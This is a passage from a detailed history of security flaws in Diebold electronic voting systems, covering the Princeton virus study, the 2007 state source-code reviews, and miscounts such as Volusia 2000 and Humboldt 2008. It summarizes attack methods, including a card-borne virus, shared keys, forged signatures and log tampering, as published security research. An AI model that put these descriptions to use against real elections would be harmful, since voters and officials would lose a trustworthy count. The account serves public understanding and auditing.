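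They wrote a program that moved votes from one candidate to another and showed that an attacker could install such a program in as little as one minute. Hursti had already found two of the methods they described. An attacker could alter the installed voting program directly, so the source code, which Shamos had thought necessary, was helpful but not essential.

The card slot and power switch were behind a small locked door. One of the Princeton researchers, who had only modest lock-picking skill, could open it in under ten seconds. RABA had already found that one key opened every terminal. After a demonstration, the Princeton group's colleague Chris Tengi noticed that the code on the key matched the code on a key he had kept from an old job, and the next day his key opened the machine. The group found that manufacturers used the same lock on office furniture, jukeboxes and hotel minibars,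 and that anyone could buy the key online.

Many people had at least a minute alone with a machine. In some counties, poll workers took the machines home the night before an election, a practice officials called "sleepovers".

The researchers also built a virus that spread between voting machines on memory cards. An infected machine copied the virus to any card inserted into it, and that card infected the next machine that started up with it inside. The virus did not need a network, because election staff would spread it when they moved cards between machines.

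In February, California's board had considered this general kind of virus on Diebold's machines and judged the near-term risk low, assuming that counties wiped their cards before each election and moved few cards between machines. The Princeton researchers quoted Diebold's own description of a different practice, in which staff used a few machines to load ballot data onto stacks of cards, then put those cards into thousands of other machines. A virus on one of those few machines could reach most of a county in a single round of preparation. How fast it spread would therefore depend on each county's procedures, and the researchers demonstrated it only in a laboratory.

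Removing the virus would have been slow. An infected bootloader could fake an update, so the only sure method was for a technician to open each machine and start it from a clean chip. The researchers also wrote a program that wiped a machine's memory, which would have destroyed the votes stored on it and disabled the machine until someone repaired it.

### Why the machine's own records could not expose the change

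The AccuVote-TS kept two copies of each vote, an event log and several counters. It stored them all in ordinary memory, so software running on the machine could rewrite both the votes and the records that might be used to check them.

Suppose 100 people use a machine, 55 voting for Adams and 45 for Baker, and a hidden program moves ten votes from Adams to Baker. The machine reports 45 for Adams and 55 for Baker, so the wrong candidate wins, but an official checking the results would find nothing wrong. The total matches the 100 voters in the sign-in book. The internal memory and the removable card agree because the program changed both copies. The log shows 100 ballots and nothing unusual, and the printed tape matches the memory.

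The sign-in book is the only one of these records that the software didn't produce, and it shows how many people voted but not how they voted. The other checks compare the program's records with each other, so they can't expose a program that falsifies all of them consistently. Encryption doesn't help either, because the machine needs the key to store votes, so a malicious program on the machine can use it too.

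Officials therefore need evidence that the software cannot rewrite later. A hand-marked paper ballot meets this need, and a touchscreen printout can too, although the software controls the printer. Wagner and colleagues considered whether a corrupted TSx could print extra records when nobody was watching or print some voters' records twice. They found no realistic way to change the result of a typical election like this undetected, because voters, poll workers or the 1 percent hand count would probably reveal the tampering. But they warned that if both the electronic and paper records were unreliable, the only solution might be a new election.

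Feldman and colleagues thought that a vendor could build a secure enough touchscreen system at a reasonable cost if it included a paper record, random audits and independent review. They expected that a similar study of another company's machines would raise similar concerns, and said they had chosen a Diebold machine because they had one.

### Diebold's replies

In May 2006 Diebold described the update flaw to its customers as a "theoretical security vulnerability" and said it was unlikely to be used. Its spokesman, David Bear, told Davey that the problem required "evil and nefarious election officials" who would sneak software into a machine. "I don't believe these evil elections people exist," he said. He said Diebold would fix the flaw in the coming months, after most of the primaries.

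The security specialist Bruce Schneier replied in *Diebold Doesn't Get It* (2006) that a company with the wrong idea of its attackers could not hope to secure its product. Bear repeated his own argument that month in The Washington Post's *Debating the Bugs of High-Tech Voting* (2006), where Shamos answered that an election should not depend on one individual. After Diebold used the argument against the Princeton study, Felten gave a longer answer in Freedom to Tinker's *Honest Election Workers*. He agreed that nearly all election workers were honest, but wrote that a dishonest person could easily become one because most places were short of workers and would accept almost any competent adult who volunteered.

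Among other objections to the study, Diebold said in September that the software was two generations old and that, as far as it knew, nobody in the country still used it. This was its best point, because the researchers had not tested a current version and acknowledged that later ones might have fixed some of the problems. They replied that the version they tested had been used in national elections, and that Diebold had made the same assurances about it then. Hursti had also found the update flaw in the newer TSx only six months before. Diebold said its current software had stronger encryption and digitally signed memory cards, but it did not say that these would stop the Princeton attacks or that it had fixed the update mechanism.

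The company also complained that the researchers had ignored security tape, numbered seals and 18 screws on the case. The researchers replied that their paper discussed the seals and that their main attack did not involve removing any screws. A seal over the door might still have revealed tampering with a single machine, if somebody inspected it. It would have done much less against the virus, because authorized staff would open the door themselves to insert an infected card and then put on a new seal. The virus spread by card, so Diebold's remark that it never connected the machines to a network was irrelevant.

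Finally, Diebold said "third party security analysis" had confirmed the accuracy of its machines. The researchers replied that every independent study they knew of had found serious problems, citing the Hopkins, SAIC, RABA and Compuware reports. They challenged the company to let outsiders examine its latest system if it believed the system was secure.

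## The state source-code reviews of 2007

The Princeton researchers had challenged Diebold in 2006 to let outsiders examine its latest system. In 2007 California, Florida and Ohio obtained the source code of systems that their counties used or planned to use, and gave it to independent experts. The experts had official permission, so they did not depend on leaked files or borrowed machines. Diebold could no longer reply that its critics had studied software from 2002.

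| State | Companies reviewed | Dates in 2007 | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Diebold, Hart InterCivic, Sequoia | May 31 to July 20 | Can an attacker defeat the system? |
| Florida | Diebold | May 14 to July 27 | Has Diebold repaired the flaws already published? |
| Ohio | Diebold, ES&S, Hart InterCivic | October 1 to December 7 | Can an attacker defeat the system, and would Ohio's procedures help? |

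### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, commissioned the University of California to carry out what she called a top-to-bottom review. David Wagner of Berkeley, who had led the 2006 study of AccuBasic, directed the source-code and documentation teams. Matt Bishop of Davis, a co-author of that study, directed the red teams and the accessibility reviewers.

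Six people read Diebold's code, including Ariel Feldman and Alex Halderman, who had worked on the Princeton study. A separate red team tried to break into the equipment. The documentation reviewers read the vendors' manuals and the testing laboratories' reports, which the public had never seen. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting Systems* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) covers this part of the Diebold review. The accessibility reviewers checked whether disabled voters, and voters who needed another language, could use the machines. The teams had about seven weeks for this work. The Diebold system included version 1.18.24 of GEMS (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*).

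According to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, the Diebold source-code team concluded that the system did not meet "the requirements for a security-critical system". The team found programming mistakes and what it called "an inherently fragile design". A programmer can correct a mistake in a few lines, but a bad design is harder to repair because it may affect every part of the system.

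Many of the mistakes were in the code that read memory cards. In one place the programmers set aside memory for a single character, then copied a whole file name into it. This flaw is called a buffer overflow, and Kohno and colleagues had found no glaring example of it in the 2002 program.

These mistakes meant that malicious code on one memory card could spread to every voting machine in a county. On election night, staff at the county office load the results from the cards, and the data on a bad card could take control of the machines there. Before the next election, those machines write the cards for all the polling places, so county staff could unknowingly distribute the malicious code to every voting machine.

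In 2006 California's expert board judged the near-term risk from viruses to be low, partly because counties moved few cards between voting machines. That practice did not protect against this attack, because every card passes through the county office. Wagner stressed that one person with no special access could start the attack.

The review also found that Diebold had not solved the problem of ballot secrecy. The touchscreen still stored votes in the order voters cast them. The Hopkins researchers had criticized its weak serial number generator in 2003, and Diebold had since replaced it with a cryptographic one, whose output should look random to anyone who does not know its starting value. But election officials knew the starting value, so they could still work out the order. The machine also recorded the time of each vote, which made the serial numbers almost irrelevant.

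### Bowen's decision

Bowen had until August 3 to decide whether the systems could stay in use, according to Blaze (2007), who led the team that read Sequoia's code. The state had published only some of the reports when it held a public hearing on July 30, so the speakers had not seen the most detailed evidence. That evidence was in the source-code reports, which the state released late on August 2, as Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007) noted.

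On August 3 Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and reapproved them with conditions. On election day, counties could use no more than one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen in each polling place, mainly for disabled voters, and had to hand-count the paper records of all votes cast on it. Counties also had to reinstall the software before the next election. The one-machine limit did not apply to Hart. The California Secretary of State also lists special rules for hand counts after elections, and later revisions to the conditions for all three companies.

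The conditions reduced the number of votes cast on Diebold's touchscreens and required that the remaining touchscreen votes be checked against paper. Most voters in the affected counties would mark paper ballots, which Diebold's scanners could still count. Diebold did not have to redesign its system before the 2008 elections, which it could hardly have done in time.

Bowen also withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus, an ES&S system that the university teams had not examined. The state commissioned a separate study, atsec's *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007), and conditionally approved the system in January 2008.

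### Florida's check of the known flaws

Florida's review was narrower. Diebold had submitted new versions of its scanner and touchscreen software for state certification, and the Department of State hired a security laboratory at Florida State University to check whether they still had the flaws described in earlier studies. The team included Bishop, Tadayoshi Kohno, who had co-written the Hopkins report, and two employees of the state's Division of Elections who were graduates or students of the university.

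*Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* (Gardner, Yasinsac et al., 2007) lists 126 reported flaws, 108 of which applied to the new software. Diebold had removed or otherwise dealt with 40 of these, partly fixed 31, and left 37 unrepaired. The review team did not search systematically for new flaws or try to break into the system by other means, so these numbers measure Diebold's response to criticism, not the security of the product. The team still came across some new flaws, which it described in a confidential appendix.

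Diebold had done best at fixing isolated programming mistakes. It had fixed 12 of the 14 listed faults in the touchscreen's AccuBasic interpreter, but only a few of those listed in the touchscreen's main program. Several faults that the Hopkins researchers had described in 2003 remained: the machine could treat an ordinary folder as the memory card, it stored its count of all the votes it had ever recorded in an ordinary file, and its results left out the candidates' names.

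Some repairs had failed. Counties could now choose their own encryption key, an improvement on one key for the whole country. But the touchscreen protected that key with a second one, which anyone who knew the method could calculate from public information about the machine.

Diebold's most serious failed repair involved digital signatures. A vendor signs a file with a secret key, and a machine uses the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the vendor and is unchanged. Diebold had added signatures to AccuBasic programs and some software updates, apparently to stop attacks like Hursti's. But the code it wrote to check them compared only a small part of the result of the public-key calculation. The reviewers could forge Diebold's signature on almost any file without knowing the secret key. They made the scanner run a false AccuBasic program and print false totals.

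In another test, Gardner and colleagues altered a scanner's memory card to swap the votes of two candidates. A hand count of the paper ballots would expose this and give the right result. An attack on the touchscreen would be harder to correct. An attacker could prepare voter cards that let people vote repeatedly, and, as with the counterfeit cards described in 2003, officials could not have identified the extra votes afterwards. The paper records would not have helped, because the machine would print a normal record for each extra vote.

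The researchers said that they neither endorsed nor condemned the system. *EVEREST* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007) reports that Diebold then updated its software and that the laboratory evaluated the changes in a supplement dated August 10, two weeks after the first report. Florida used its review to get specific faults fixed, while California used its own to decide how much to rely on the machines. Two weeks might be enough to correct the code that checked signatures, but not to change how the whole system managed its keys. Gardner and colleagues warned that repairs added to an insecure design had already introduced new faults.

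### Ohio's EVEREST review

Jennifer Brunner, Ohio's new secretary of state, had promised a review of the state's voting systems. Diebold, by then called Premier, supplied 48 of Ohio's 88 counties, and 47 of those used mainly its touchscreens. Ohio had added Digital Guardian, a commercial security program, to the GEMS computers because of earlier studies.

*Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007) describes a larger project than California's or Florida's. A security company, MicroSolved, attacked the systems without seeing the source code. SysTest, a federally accredited testing laboratory, examined performance, software versions and the counties' procedures. Academic teams had both the source code and the machines. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, working with Harri Hursti, studied the Diebold and Hart systems, while a University of Pennsylvania team and a group from WebWise Security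 studied the ES&S systems. Twelve county election officials, six from each party, reviewed the findings.

The academic teams received the code on October 1 and most of the equipment over the following weeks. The code lacked some parts, including the bootloaders and components the vendors had licensed from other companies. The researchers could not build working systems from the code, so they could not confirm that it matched the programs on the machines.

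They nevertheless confirmed many earlier findings about Diebold and added new ones:

- The touchscreens in Ohio still accepted replacement software from a memory card without checking its origin, and kept no record of the change. The newer version that Florida examined restricted some of these updates, but its protections had weaknesses too.
- All the touchscreens in a county still shared one key, and if it leaked, nobody could tell which machine it had come from.
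- Within a few minutes, the researchers wrote a program that could read and change the election database on a GEMS computer. They could also disable or bypass Digital Guardian.
- The scanner's event log had room for 512 entries. After that, each new entry erased the oldest, so an attacker who caused enough harmless errors could erase the evidence.

GEMS also crashed often during normal use, which would make it harder for officials to recognize a deliberate crash.

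In Ohio, McDaniel and colleagues concluded that Diebold's system "lacks the technical protections necessary to guarantee a trustworthy election". They saw no improvement after six years of reviews and thought Diebold needed to redesign the system. Florida reviewed a different version, which Diebold was trying to get approved, and this helps explain why its report found that Diebold had fixed or improved 71 of the 108 flaws. Ohio reviewed the software its counties were using. Diebold had offered Ohio the newer version but failed to deliver it in time. The Ohio researchers also mainly criticized the underlying design, which many of the repairs counted in Florida had not changed.

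Brunner recommended that Ohio stop using touchscreens and stop counting votes at polling places. Voters would mark paper ballots, and high-speed scanners at the county offices would count them. Disabled voters would use a machine that marked a paper ballot but did not count it. Scanners at polling places could still warn voters about mistakes. She also proposed combining precincts into larger voting centers, with a trial in March 2008 and statewide use that November if the legislature provided the money by mid-April.

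Her plan would have removed thousands of memory cards, the easiest route for a virus, from the system. It would also have made the count depend more on the central computers, where the researchers had found some of the worst problems. Paper ballots made that greater dependence acceptable only if officials kept them secure on the way to the county office and checked some of the scanners' results by hand.

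### One company or the whole industry

The other companies' systems had the same kinds of faults. On all three systems reviewed in California, malicious code could spread through a county. On Hart's system, it could spread when staff connected each voting machine by cable to a county computer after an election. An infected machine could take over the computer, which could then install malicious software on every machine connected afterwards.

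Hart's machines accepted new software from the county computer without checking that it was genuine. Hart also tried to hide the order in which votes were cast, but its event log revealed it. Sequoia had invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which Wagner ridiculed because it did little more than add the same letters to the end of each one. The team that read Sequoia's code found no case in which the company had used cryptography correctly for its intended purpose.

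McDaniel and colleagues described Ohio's study of ES&S as the first detailed security review of that company's system. The researchers could compromise nearly every piece of its polling-place equipment without knowing a password. A voter could misalign a touchscreen in about a minute, so that it refused votes for one candidate or recorded them for another. The researchers also demonstrated a virus that could spread from a polling place to the central system. They considered the faults so widespread that new procedures alone were unlikely to improve security much.

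A key to a Diebold ballot box also opened Hart's, and Hart's key opened Diebold's, which suggests that the companies had invested little in physical security. MicroSolved tested each company's system against twelve basic security requirements, and Hart's met none of them. In Ohio, all three companies' systems failed to protect elections from dishonest insiders, used security technology badly, and kept logs that the people being monitored could forge or erase.

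These findings show that Diebold's faults were typical of the industry, and that a county could not have avoided them by buying from Hart, Sequoia or ES&S. Compuware's tests for Ohio had produced similar evidence in 2003. Brunner blamed both the companies and the federal authorities, who had never required voting machines to meet the security standards that applied to other computer systems. Security is expensive to build and hard for buyers to see, so vendors have little commercial reason to provide it if the certification process does not test for it.

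The reviews did not establish which system was safest. McDaniel and colleagues declined to compare the companies, and one system may have more published flaws only because more people have examined it. Leaked code and borrowed machines had given researchers a head start of several years on Diebold's systems. That attention also makes Diebold's record worse in one respect, because the company had been hearing about some of these flaws since 2003 and about the shared key since 1997.

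### Safeguards outside the tests

Vendors and election officials objected that California's red teams had attacked the machines without the locks, seals, guards and checks that counties used in real elections. That description was accurate. Bishop wrote that the teams had made no assumptions about such safeguards, and he limited his conclusion to those conditions. Testing the machine alone shows how much protection the procedures must provide, and counties differ in their procedures and do not always follow them.

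Blaze thought the criticism of the red teams was unfair and argued that the source-code reports addressed many of the supposed shortcomings. The virus, for example, would enter the system when authorized staff loaded a card on election night.

Florida's and Ohio's reviewers gave procedures more attention. In Florida, Gardner and colleagues listed what an attacker would need to exploit many of the flaws, and what officials or Diebold could do about them. In Ohio, the academic teams were supposed to say whether the state's existing rules would stop each attack, with support from two specialists in election procedures. The researchers found helpful procedures for some problems but no practical ones for many others. To protect the unguarded data on the scanner's memory cards, for instance, officials would have to control access so strictly that poll workers could no longer take machines home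 before an election.

SysTest's work in Ohio also showed that officials could not assume the safeguards were in place. SysTest found significant controls in the counties it sampled, but more than one had no written security plan and relied on what a single employee remembered. Counties did not have verified lists of their memory cards' serial numbers. Many offices were poorly protected after hours, and on election night the presiding poll worker might take the ballots to the county office alone, although the rules there required a member of each party to handle them together.

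The county officials who reviewed the academic report still found much of it unrealistic. They called some of the language "over-hyped", objected to the phrase "malicious election officials", and wanted the researchers to rate each attack as likely or unlikely. They thought that testing ballot secrecy with a stack of ten ballots proved little, and suggested using 350. They suspected supposition and bias in the introductory chapters. Yet the three officials who scored the report gave its sections on all three companies an average of more than four out of five for overall quality.

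The request for probabilities was reasonable, because a county with a limited budget needs to know which attacks to prevent first. But the researchers had excluded such estimates from their study, and they would have had little to base them on, because nobody knew how often people had tried to tamper with voting machines and a successful attack might leave no trace. The suspicion of bias also had some basis, since several reviewers had criticized Diebold before. But MicroSolved, which had not taken part in the earlier Diebold studies and did not see the source code, also found serious weaknesses in all three systems. Brunner accepted that many of the attacks might be uncommon in practice, but she thought voters could not have confidence in machines with no built-in protection against them.

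### Public and confidential reports

All three states published long reports and kept some of the details secret. Under Florida's contract, the public part of the report contained the known flaws, the team's judgment on whether Diebold had repaired each one, and its reasons. The confidential appendices contained the company's proprietary information, detailed attack instructions, and new flaws outside the scope of the study. The researchers said that the public part could stand on its own.

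California published separate reports on each company's code, along with a statement by Wagner on how the teams would protect sensitive information. Ohio's academic report described the problems openly and put further details in private appendices. It printed the headings of those appendices, so readers could see what kinds of flaws the state was withholding.

The public reports from 2007 were a great improvement on Maryland's heavily redacted version of the SAIC report. A county official or a member of the public could now look up a flaw in Diebold's system and ask whether the company had fixed it, without learning how to exploit it.

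The confidential parts were harder for other states' reviewers to obtain. Diebold gave the Florida team a private appendix from California's 2006 review. The company let the Ohio researchers see the full California and Florida reports only after weeks of negotiation, and only with a lawyer present and restrictions on taking notes. They got access on November 19, when they had almost finished their work. Hart never let them see the full report on its system, so they could not confirm or reject one of California's findings about it. The researchers wrote that they had wasted valuable time rediscovering what earlier teams already knew. Gardner and colleagues had recommended standard ways for states to share their results, partly because many states could not afford a thorough review of their own.

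## Counting errors in real elections and claims of fraud, 2000 to 2009

The state reviews of 2007 established that an attacker could exploit Diebold's systems. The systems had also miscounted votes in real elections in several well-documented cases. A flaw or an error alone does not prove fraud, which requires evidence that somebody changed a count on purpose, but some of Diebold's critics treated the flaws and errors as proof.

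### Minus 16,022 votes in Volusia County

In November 2000, Volusia County, Florida, counted paper ballots with AccuVote scanners from Global Election Systems, a company Diebold later bought. The scanners normally sent their results by modem. Precinct 216 had modem trouble on election night, so workers loaded its memory card into the central computer. An observer then noticed that Al Gore's total had gone down. Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call* reported that 412 people had voted in the precinct, but the computer showed 2,813 votes for George W. Bush and minus 16,022 for Gore. It gave the real vote as 193 for Gore and 22 for Bush, which does not account for all 412 voters.

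The county cleared the precinct's results and reloaded them successfully. By then the false total had reached news organizations. Together with a smaller error in Brevard County, it raised Bush's apparent lead in Florida from about 27,000 votes to more than 51,000. The television networks declared Bush the winner, and Gore called him to concede, then withdrew the concession. In a letter to Congress, CBS's president blamed a "very significant computer error," according to CBS News' *Why Network Calls Were Wrong*. CBS's own inquiry later concluded that the network would not have called Florida for Bush at 2:17 a.m. without the two counties' errors.

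The public explanation was a faulty memory card, but Global's engineers were less certain. In January 2001 a county employee facing an audit asked the company to explain the negative total. *The Diebold Memos' Smoking Gun*, by Alastair Thompson, reprinted the staff's leaked e-mails. One engineer, Ken Clark, reasoned that the card could not have been corrupt because, as he understood it, the county had fixed the problem by reloading the same card. Another, Talbot Iredale, found that the computer had received data from two different cards about an hour apart, when he expected only one, and neither man knew where the second card was. Iredale thought a corrupt card was the most likely cause, but he also listed the possibility that the second card came from an unauthorized source.

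Thompson claimed in his headline that the memos disclosed vote fraud, but they did not. He also argued that the total number of votes had stayed the same and that this could not happen by chance. But Iredale had written that the presidential totals were wrong and that the numbers added up in all the other races. The second card deserved an investigation, but a large negative total in a small precinct would have been a poor way to steal votes, because it was very likely to attract attention and the county still had the paper ballots.

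Clark suggested a simple fix, which was to have the software check that the votes for all candidates, plus any votes left unused, matched the number of ballots. A precinct with 412 ballots could then never report thousands of votes for one presidential candidate. The memos also describe another error in the county, when a scanner reported corrupted counters and a poll worker reset it but failed to rescan more than 300 ballots. A hand count exposed that mistake.

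### Cuyahoga County's scanners

Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, first used its Diebold system in the primary of May 2, 2006. According to the *Final Report of the Cuyahoga County Election Review Panel* (Hoke, Adrine and Hayes, 2006), the county's elections director reported at about 2 a.m. on election day that the scanners for absentee ballots had failed their accuracy tests. Temporary workers had to count about 17,000 paper ballots by hand, which took five days.

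Diebold said that Cuyahoga County's new printer had produced ballots with the wrong layout, while county officials said that Diebold had tested the scanners too late to fix any problems, according to the Associated Press' *Ballot count continues in Cuyahoga County*. Mazzolini (2006), in *How the vote got messed up*, compared Cuyahoga with neighboring Lorain County, which used the same scanners. Both counties had to wire the scanners directly to the election computers because the memory cards could not hold enough different ballots. Lorain finished testing on April 19 and counted its votes on time. Cuyahoga received its test ballots on April 30 and began testing the day before the election.

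Lorain's experience suggests that the scanners could work if a county prepared them properly, but it does not show whether the printing or the setup caused the failure in Cuyahoga. The test at least kept the scanners from producing a false result. Cuyahoga also lost track of touchscreen memory cards from 74 polling places and was still looking for cards from 20 of them two days later. Officials planned to use the machines' paper records if they could not find the cards.

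The Election Science Institute, a nonprofit that the county hired, found "shortcomings with extremely serious consequences", according to Salon's *Paging Kenneth Blackwell* (2006). A later audit of the county's other voting in 2006 found that staff had scanned some batches of ballots twice, and had deleted others because of flawed data and forgotten to rescan them, according to Election Updates' *Audit Finds Many Faults in Cleveland’s ’06 Voting* (2007). The auditors also noted that Diebold's system used a Microsoft database with a history of problems that could corrupt data.

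### Votes lost during uploading in Ohio

After Ohio's March 2008 primary, officials in Butler County discovered that their central computer had missed two touchscreen memory cards containing 105 votes. The computer had shown every card as read, according to VotersUnite's *Butler County missed 105 votes*. The county added the votes before approving the final results. Its elections director, Betty McGary, worried that normal auditing might not have caught the error, at least not right away.

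In May, Diebold suggested that human error or a conflict with antivirus software was to blame. In August, according to Computerworld New Zealand, the company instead attributed the problem to a logic error in GEMS, which could drop votes even on a computer without the antivirus program. The error could occur when staff uploaded several cards at the same time. Counties with touchscreens were at greater risk because every touchscreen had its own card. A county that believed the first explanation might have removed its antivirus software and still lost votes.

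Accounts differ on how many votes were dropped. Computerworld New Zealand reported hundreds of lost votes in 11 counties in the March primary. The New York Sun's *Voting Machine Maker Cautions Against Dropped Votes* reported at least 1,000 in nine counties since 2006 and said officials had corrected every case within hours. Diebold warned customers in 34 states. The Washington Post's *Ohio Voting Machines Contained Programming Error That Dropped Votes* (2008) reported that Maryland already had a safeguard, because its counties reloaded every card the day after an election to check the totals. The cards still held the votes, so a second upload could recover any the first had missed.

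Montgomery County lost five votes in a different way that November. Neither the original count nor the official recount found them. They were found only because their precinct was part of a special statewide audit that Brunner had ordered (Hulsey 2008, *Board of Elections*). Diebold blamed a damaged memory card, but Hulsey (2009) reported in *Broken memory card blamed in lost ballots* that the company had not explained why its software failed to detect the damage.

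### The missing ballots in Humboldt County

Humboldt County, in northern California, used GEMS to count paper ballots. After the disputed election of 2000, Kevin Collins, a commercial fisherman there, had the idea of letting the public recount ballots themselves. Carolyn Crnich, the county's chief election official, supported him and found the money, according to the North Coast Journal's *Deck Zero*. In their Election Transparency Project, staff and volunteers put every ballot through a separate scanner after the official count and posted the images online. Mitch Trachtenberg, a local software developer, wrote an open-source program called Ballot Browser to count the votes in the images. The group tried the method in June 2008 and scanned all the ballots from that November's presidential election.

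They finished on Sunday, November 30, with 216 more ballots than were in the official results. Trachtenberg (2008), in *We Scanned More Ballots than were in the Official Results*, described using Ballot Browser to trace most of the difference to one precinct in Eureka. Crnich checked that precinct's records and found a stack of 197 mail ballots that her staff had scanned but GEMS had left out of the total. The county had already certified the results. Greenson (2008), in *Software glitch yields inaccurate election results*, reported that the missing ballots would not have changed the outcome of any race.

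GEMS stored scanned ballots in numbered batches called decks, starting with deck 0. Staff sometimes had to delete a deck and rescan it to correct a mistake. In version 1.18.19, deleting a later deck could also delete deck 0, according to California's explanation, quoted in Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009). This happened if staff had closed and reopened the counting window after scanning deck 0.

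Suppose a county scans decks 0, 1 and 2, each with 200 ballots, and closes and reopens the window. Staff notice a problem with deck 2, delete it and scan it again. GEMS should now have 600 ballots, but it has only 400 and has given no warning.

Diebold had known about the fault since at least October 2004, when it e-mailed counties a workaround. They were to create an empty deck 0 and delete it before counting any ballots. Diebold called the instructions very important but described the danger only as "deleting other decks under certain conditions" and did not explain that valid votes could disappear. Humboldt had once followed the workaround, but Crnich, who took charge of the county's elections in 2007, had never seen the e-mail. Santa Barbara and San Luis Obispo counties used the same version in November 2008 and had no similar trouble.

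Diebold did not report the fault to California's secretary of state, the Election Assistance Commission or the state election directors' association. Its spokesman, Chris Riggall, told Route Fifty that no procedure for such reports existed in 2004. He said Diebold had repeatedly discussed the fault with the three affected counties and urged them to install a corrected version, but all three had declined and received the state's permission to keep the old one. The counties therefore share some of the blame, but California had approved their choice without knowing about the fault. The state's 2007 review could not have been expected to reveal the fault, because the reviewers examined version 1.18.24, in which Diebold had already fixed it.

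In January 2009 the project found that the official results also counted 57 ballots from another precinct twice. Staff had run them through the same scanner on the same day as the 197 missing ballots, so Crnich thought the two errors might be related. Trachtenberg thought operator error was more likely. The project itself had mistakenly posted 63 duplicate images, according to the Times-Standard's *New error found in county election results* (2009).

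Trachtenberg concluded that votes were "too important to be counted by secret code". The discovery supports independent counting more directly than open code, because the volunteers made it without reading the GEMS source code, and their method would also have exposed an error in an open-source program. Riggall pointed out that the certification authorities had full access to the code and had approved it. Secrecy did harm in Humboldt mainly because the state was unaware of a fault that the company had known about for four years. The Humboldt County Civil Grand Jury's *Humboldt County Elections Integrity* reports that the project was still scanning the county's ballots in November 2022.

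### What the GEMS audit logs left out

An audit log is supposed to record each important action on a computer so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. Crnich found no trace of the missing deck in the regular GEMS log, although a printed receipt showed that a worker had scanned it. The log also omitted a deck that she had deleted on purpose. She found a sign of the missing deck only in a backup from before the election, according to Princeton CITP's *Election Transparency Project Finds Ballot-Counting Bug* (2008). Diebold determined that the deck disappeared between the processing of decks 131 and 135, but Crnich could not remember deleting anything that would explain it.

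California's investigators found that GEMS had also recorded the wrong date and time for some events. Two of its logs had a "clear" button that let an operator erase them. Lowell Finley, a deputy secretary of state, said this violated the federal requirement for a permanent record of all activity related to the count. Justin Bales, a Diebold manager, said the company had added the button for counties that set up a new election by copying an old one's database and wanted to start with an empty log. He said there had been no malicious intent.

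At a hearing on March 17, 2009, Bales confirmed that every version of GEMS failed to log deletions. Zetter reported in *Diebold Admits Systemic Audit Log Failure; State Vows Inquiry* (2009) that more than 1,400 election districts in 31 states used the program. Bales said the logs had not changed since the company created GEMS more than ten years earlier. He told a state official that the company had not yet done anything about the problem.

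Kim Alexander, president of the California Voter Foundation, said that vendors and counties had long promoted audit logs as the main safeguard for paperless machines. The Princeton researchers had shown in 2006 that malicious software could falsify a touchscreen's log. GEMS did not log the deletion of votes even when nobody had tampered with the software. An investigator who found votes missing could not use such a log to determine whether they had been lost by accident or stolen, and a log with no suspicious entries was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

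Riggall dismissed the finding that GEMS violated federal standards as "Monday morning quarterbacking" of a fully certified system. Bowen withdrew approval of version 1.18.19 on March 31, and Diebold did not object. She also sponsored a bill requiring vendors to report newly discovered flaws to the state, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Debra Bowen Withdraws State Approval of Premier Voting System* (2009). Humboldt decided to change vendors, while the other two counties accepted a newer version of GEMS. That version had neither the deck 0 fault nor the "clear" button, but by Bales's account it still did not log deletions.

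### O'Dell's letter and the Ohio result of 2004

In August 2003, while Diebold was trying to sell voting machines to Ohio, its chief executive, Walden O'Dell, sent a fundraising letter to Ohio Republicans saying he was "committed to helping Ohio deliver its electoral votes" to President Bush. O'Dell later called the sentence a poor choice of words and promised to keep a lower political profile. He also pointed out that a registered Democrat ran Diebold's voting subsidiary from Texas. He resigned in December 2005, after reports that the company faced securities fraud litigation.

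The letter showed that O'Dell was raising money for a candidate while his company sought to supply the machines that would count that candidate's votes. Election officials should have taken this conflict of interest seriously. But a fundraiser's promise to help deliver a state is ordinary campaign language and is not evidence of a plan to alter the count.

Ohio had not yet installed Diebold's touchscreens when Bush won the state in November 2004. The win gave him a second term, and many people later connected it with O'Dell's promise. A 2004 state law required every touchscreen to produce a paper record, and Ohio did not approve Diebold's model with a printer until April 2005, according to Hoke and colleagues. Cuyahoga, the state's largest county, used punch cards until it introduced the Diebold system in the May 2006 primary. VotersUnite's *Confusion, delayed results mark first punch-card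 free election* reported that this primary was the first election in which all 88 counties used touchscreens or optical scanners.

Some counties had given up punch cards before 2004, so these dates do not rule out Diebold scanners somewhere in the state. But scanners count paper ballots, which officials can recount. Ohio also had serious administrative problems that year. Local officials were slow to process registrations and absentee ballot applications, and the secretary of state's office issued confusing instructions. These failures may have deprived people of their votes, but they are not evidence that Diebold's software changed any.

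### The allegations about Georgia in 2002

Georgia used Diebold touchscreens statewide in November 2002, when Republicans defeated the state's Democratic governor and one of its Democratic senators. Suspicion centered on software patches that Diebold had installed before the election, and it grew when people found a file called "rob-georgia.zip" on the company's open server. Harris devoted a chapter of her book to the file and asked in the chapter's title whether "rob" was a noun or a verb. "Rob" could have been an employee's name, and the file name isn't evidence of what the software did.

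Stephen Spoonamore later made a more specific claim, that a Diebold executive had personally installed a patch. Even if true, this would show only that the company had handled the machines irregularly.

The machines could also miscount votes without any fraud. In April 2002, the AccuVote-TS misreported hundreds of votes in six races in Johnson County, Kansas, according to VotersUnite's *Diebold in the News*, and Diebold attributed the mistake to its software. Officials noticed and ordered a recount, but they might have missed a smaller error or one that produced plausible totals.

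Investigators would have needed an independent record of the votes, or reliable copies of the software that each machine ran on election day, to test the claims about Georgia. Examining the patch could have shown whether it contained malicious code, but not whether every machine had run that version and nothing else. A malicious program could also have deleted itself after voting ended. Pre-election polls could not prove or disprove the claims, because a surprising result may only mean that the polls were wrong.

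In Volusia and Humboldt, officials could check the count against ballots that voters had marked themselves. Georgia had no such ballots, so neither critics nor the state could prove whether the count was right or whether anyone had stolen the election.

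## The dispute over publishing voting software, 2003 to 2010

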